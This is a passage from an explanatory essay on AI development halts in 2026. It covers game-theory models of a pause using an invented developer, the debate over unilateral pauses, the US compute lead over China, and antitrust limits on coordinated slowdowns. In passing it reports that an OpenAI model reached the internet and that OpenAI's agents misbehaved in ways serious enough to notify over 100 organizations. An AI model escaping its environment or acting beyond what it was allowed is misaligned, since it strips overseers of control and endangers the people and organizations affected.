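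An agency's threshold can erode too, especially if the companies supply most of the evidence and can afford the most lobbyists. The rules in Northfield's amendment clause, including the ban on changes during a halt, would also help here. If a test became useless, the old limit would stay in force until the agency approved a new test.

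## Whether a halt can survive competition

Until a public authority can order every developer to stop, a company that halts must expect its rivals to keep working. A visible halt shows them that they can gain ground, and its stated scope and restart condition let them estimate how much. But it also shows them that they can stop without falling behind the company that halted. Whether they stop depends on what they would gain by continuing alone.

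### Two games

Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, has one rival, Westlake. Each can stop training stronger models for a year or carry on. The table gives the value of each outcome to either company in two games.

| Outcome for a company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 |
| Both carry on | 0 | 0 |
| It stops alone | −1 | −1 |
| It carries on while the other stops | 4 | 2 |

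In the prisoner's dilemma, Westlake does better by racing whatever Northfield does. If Northfield stops, Westlake gets 4 instead of 3, and if Northfield races, Westlake gets 0 instead of −1. Northfield reasons the same way, so both race and get nothing, although both would prefer a joint halt. In the assurance game, racing alone is worth only 2, so Westlake would rather join a halt than exploit it. It races only if it fears that Northfield is racing too.

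A company that mainly wants to win the market is probably in the prisoner's dilemma. A company that thinks its next model might escape its control is more likely to be in the assurance game, because it would also suffer if it did.

The remedy depends on which game the companies are in. In the assurance game, good evidence that a rival has stopped is enough to make a company stop. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, such evidence makes no difference, so somebody has to make racing less attractive. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 1 for racing while the rival stops would be enough.

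Repetition can also help. Suppose the companies face the same prisoner's dilemma every quarter, and each stays stopped only while the other does. A company that breaks the halt gets 4 instead of 3 once, and then 0 in every later quarter. Breaking the halt doesn't leave it better off if the chance of another round is always at least 25 percent. If the other company takes two quarters to notice, that chance has to be at least 50 percent, so quick detection makes a joint halt easier to sustain. But a company that expects one breakthrough to settle the race doesn't expect any later rounds, so the threat of losing the halt won't deter it.

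Researchers had applied this reasoning to AI well before the halts of 2026. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to give up safety. A halted company should therefore show clearly that its work has stopped, but be more careful about revealing how capable the halted model is.

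*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that calls the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem. All the developers would gain from cooperating, but each "believes it is in their interest to defect". Felstead adds that each company may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

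### How sure a company has to be

Now suppose Northfield stops first, where Westlake can see it. Let $B$ be the value to Northfield of a joint halt, $C$ the cost of halting alone, and $p$ the chance that Westlake follows. If Northfield doesn't stop, both companies carry on and Northfield gets zero. Stopping is better on average when

$$pB-(1-p)C>0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

With $B=3$ and $C=1$, Northfield should stop if it thinks Westlake is more than 25 percent likely to follow. Stopping first can therefore be worthwhile even when the rival will probably keep racing.

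Northfield would need more confidence if the companies had to choose without seeing each other's choice. In the assurance game, carrying on would then be worth $2p$ on average, because Westlake might be stopping anyway. Stopping would be better only if $3p-(1-p)>2p$, which requires $p$ to be above 50 percent. Going first in public halves the confidence Northfield needs, because Westlake can respond to Northfield's choice.

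These numbers overstate the case for stopping in two ways. First, a joint halt benefits the public more than the companies. If Northfield values the joint halt at only 1, it needs to be more than 50 percent sure that Westlake will follow. Second, real developers have several rivals. If a halt were worthwhile only when three rivals, deciding independently, all followed, each would have to be about 63 percent likely to do so, since $0.63^3 \approx 0.25$.

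A shorter commitment lowers $C$, the loss from halting alone. If $C$ is 1 for a full year and builds up evenly, Northfield could stop for three months and resume if Westlake hadn't followed. $C$ would then be 0.25, and the required chance of Westlake following would fall to about 8 percent. However, Westlake may also be less likely to follow, because it can wait three months. The halt has to last long enough for a rival to check that it is real, decide to follow, and stop its own work.

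### The case against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI risk argued about whether a careful company should stop even if nobody else will. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized a strategy he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue, and their employees should quit. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

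*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause that the most careful companies work out among themselves. He objects to telling those companies to give up if both fail, because the least careful ones would then build the most powerful AI. He compares this to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

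Alexander calls working for a global pause Plan A, and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. Under Plan C, careful companies would build up a lead now and pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They would then concentrate on making one system safe and release it just before the careless companies caught up. If the careful companies stop early, or their safety-minded staff leave, nobody can do this.

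Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead and some market power before they can reduce the risk by monitoring training more closely or delaying when a situation looks dangerous. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker describes the views in it as independent.

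Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to stay in the race because he believes in a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safe practice is possible and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

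Plan C is right that one company's departure doesn't remove its rivals, and that somebody should prepare for the case in which no agreement is ever reached. But the plan depends on the careful companies recognizing the critical moment and then stopping, when they would lose the most by stopping. It is already hard to tell from tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a lead of a few months gives companies little time for the work that Plan C leaves until the end.

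### Stopping first, for a limited time

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announce that it has stopped capabilities research. The halt could cover only frontier training runs, or small experiments as well. The company would move the affected staff to alignment and product work, and would resume training if the halt didn't lead others to pause.

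The company would define the halt by its own projects and teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It would invite other companies and governments to improve the definition later. In the terms of the Northfield example, Irving's plan lowers $C$ because the company keeps its staff, can go on improving its products, and isn't committed to staying stopped while others race ahead.

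Irving disagrees that Alexander's second choice, a pause agreed among the careful companies, would be easier to get. A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until a rival acts. But to keep it, the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies seldom do that. Suppose Northfield has promised to stop if its rivals do. Westlake announces that it has stopped training but keeps running experiments, a third company says nothing, and a fourth denies having a comparable model. Northfield's executives could honestly disagree about whether they now have to stop, and they have strong commercial reasons to decide that they don't.

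Anthropic made a conditional offer of this sort in June 2026. Felstead quotes its statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic also wanted the participants to come from several countries. Nobody had a way to verify such a halt, so the offer did not require Anthropic to do anything. If every developer made the same offer, they could all keep it without stopping.

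Irving's plan still involves some ambiguous evidence, because the company must eventually decide whether others have followed, and it will be eager to get back to work. But by then it has already stopped, so its rivals have something definite to respond to. A company could reduce the temptation to resume by announcing at the start how long it will wait and what it will count as following.

The AI Futures Project would apply a similar plan to countries. Lifland writes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland expects making the risk very small to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow without an agreement.

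### The case for stopping

Mowshowitz starts from a moral presumption that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and should tell others to stop too, unless they have a very good reason to continue. He accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is best but probably won't happen, but disagrees that stopping unilaterally must damage the fallback. Extreme versions might, but he expects, without being certain, that reasonable ones would help on balance even under Plan C. Advancing capabilities uses up time that any plan needs, and people who quit and raise the alarm can help persuade the public.

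In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C as a rule for everyone. He argues that if all developers did what Plan C tells the careful ones to do, each would decide that it was the good side and accelerate to stay ahead of the bad side. He therefore thinks the plan amounts to much the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, even though Alexander reaches it reluctantly. Alexander himself once argued for methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, but racing works equally well for both. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his argument.

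Pace attacks Alexander's analogies, arguing that a careful AI company might build the model that causes the catastrophe, whereas Ukraine's army is unlikely to destroy the country it defends. Pace suggests a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterward. If the government stopped the cartels, it would be unlikely to reward the citizens' militia.

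Pace's objection shows that the two sides differ over how much safer a careful company's model is than its rivals' models. If it is fairly safe, stopping mainly gives up influence to someone worse. If it is nearly as dangerous as anyone else's, stopping removes one of the likely causes of a disaster and gives the others a little more time. Nobody can yet measure this difference, which is one reason the argument is so hard to settle. Given this uncertainty, Irving's limited halt looks like the best option. It tests whether rivals will follow, and if they don't, the company still has most of the position that Alexander wants it to keep.

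### What developers say and what they do

Many people inside the companies say they want a joint slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that acceleration. The signers listed by Fortune (2026) include Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

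The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival companies would prefer a joint halt, or at least the option of one, to an unrestricted race. It can't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because players in that game also prefer a joint halt to a joint race. A company that planned to exploit any rival's voluntary halt could still sincerely ask the government to stop everyone at once. The signers also spoke for themselves and didn't promise to stop anything. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

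Evidence of how companies act after a rival has visibly stopped would be much better, but little exists so far. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, and Felstead notes that no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

Company leaders have since become more willing to endorse the idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reported that when Amodei called in September for all companies to slow down, Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed. Neither is known to have stopped any training in response. OpenAI did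 halt training about a week later, but the reason was that a model had reached the internet. OpenAI also didn't match Anthropic's six-week delay in November.

This record is only weak evidence that rivals won't follow a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer pauses too late for rivals to join them. None of the year's halts came with an invitation to match it, a deadline for doing so, or evidence that outsiders could check. No developer has yet tried a halt like the one Irving describes.

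OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, but gave them less access. This fits Amodei's Race to the Top, but it also shows that a rival may copy a practice in a weaker form. A company gives up far more by halting than by admitting a few evaluators, so a halt is a much harder test of whether rivals will follow.

### The lead over China

Even if all the American companies stopped, Chinese developers might not. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complains that opponents often respond to a proposed joint pause with China as though America would be stopping alone. The two proposals need separate answers, because a joint pause depends mostly on whether each country could catch the other cheating, while a pause by America alone depends on how far ahead it is and how fast China could catch up.

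In the essay that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete six-month halt could therefore erase that lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, argues that this is the wrong lead to measure. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speedup is less than 3.5 times because running more experiments at once doesn't speed up research proportionally.

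The United States could therefore slow its research and still keep up. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. The United States has 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much. Even with models no better than China's, it could use this compute to run far more AI workers, or more AI systems defending against attack.

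Parrack adds that a slower pace might not delay overall progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' misbehavior. Slower research would also give companies time to improve their security, which matters because a lead in models is worth little if China can steal the weights or copy the methods.

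One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Suppose America has nine units of compute, split equally among five companies, and China has one. If each American company may use 15 percent of its compute for research, it has 0.27 units for that purpose, while a pooled Chinese project using half of China's compute has 0.5. The American companies would still do more research in total, but the cap could leave each of them behind the Chinese project unless they shared their results.

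Another objection is that the export controls limiting China's access to advanced chips might fail during the slowdown. If China doubled its compute while America's stayed the same, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 9 to 4.5. America would still have a large advantage, but a slowdown planned around the higher ratio would need to change. The United States would have to keep estimating China's compute and decide in advance at what ratio it would speed up again.

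The remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident, perhaps by missing a Chinese breakthrough. At 1.9 times China's speed, an American company six months behind would need about 6.7 months to catch up ($6/0.9$). But Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes equally capable models. If better models were already doing much of China's research, the American speed advantage would be smaller, and catching up might take far longer or never happen. This is the most worrying of the three objections because better AI could widen the gap.

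Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and considers only how much it would harm national security. The analysis also concerns research that continues below full speed, such as under a compute cap. A country that does no research gets no benefit from faster research until it restarts. The compute lead is therefore a good argument that America can slow down, or halt briefly, without too much risk to its national security, but a much weaker argument that it can stop alone for years.

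### What competition law allows

American companies that wanted to stop together would also face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement to stop developing new products looks a lot like one.

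The legal risk depends on how the halt works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It then notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced. Felstead compares several versions:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
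| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court might condemn the agreement automatically |

The features that make a joint halt credible also make it easier to attack in court. Firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and establish what its terms were.

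Companies couldn't count on safety as a defense in an antitrust suit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored halt that prevents a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

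In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division were sued soon after their leaders had endorsed a slowdown. The plaintiffs allege that the companies harmed paying subscribers by agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) adds that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots brought the case as a proposed class action. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, which should be harder because the companies did not match each other's halts. Even so, the case may make executives more reluctant to discuss a joint halt.

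AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

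It is reasonable to suspect that the leading companies might use a joint halt to protect their position, especially if its rules also stopped smaller rivals from catching up. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The agencies could specify which kinds of safety cooperation a court should weigh under the rule of reason.

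Companies currently have little guidance on cooperating with competitors. Just Security explains that the Justice Department and the FTC's general guidelines on the subject are no longer in force, and that getting an official opinion on a specific plan often takes months. The halts of 2026 each lasted only days or weeks. The two agencies have opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents have asked for protection for safety work.

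Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, but unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. The law could penalize companies that kept going, which would also address the prisoner's dilemma.

Without a statute, a company takes the least legal risk if it decides on its own to stop, as Irving proposes. Northfield could safely publish what it has stopped, evidence that it has stopped, and when it will reconsider. Its lawyers would probably object if it added that it would resume unless Westlake stopped too, because that could look like an invitation to collude. The FTC has treated such invitations as unlawful even when no competitor accepted them.
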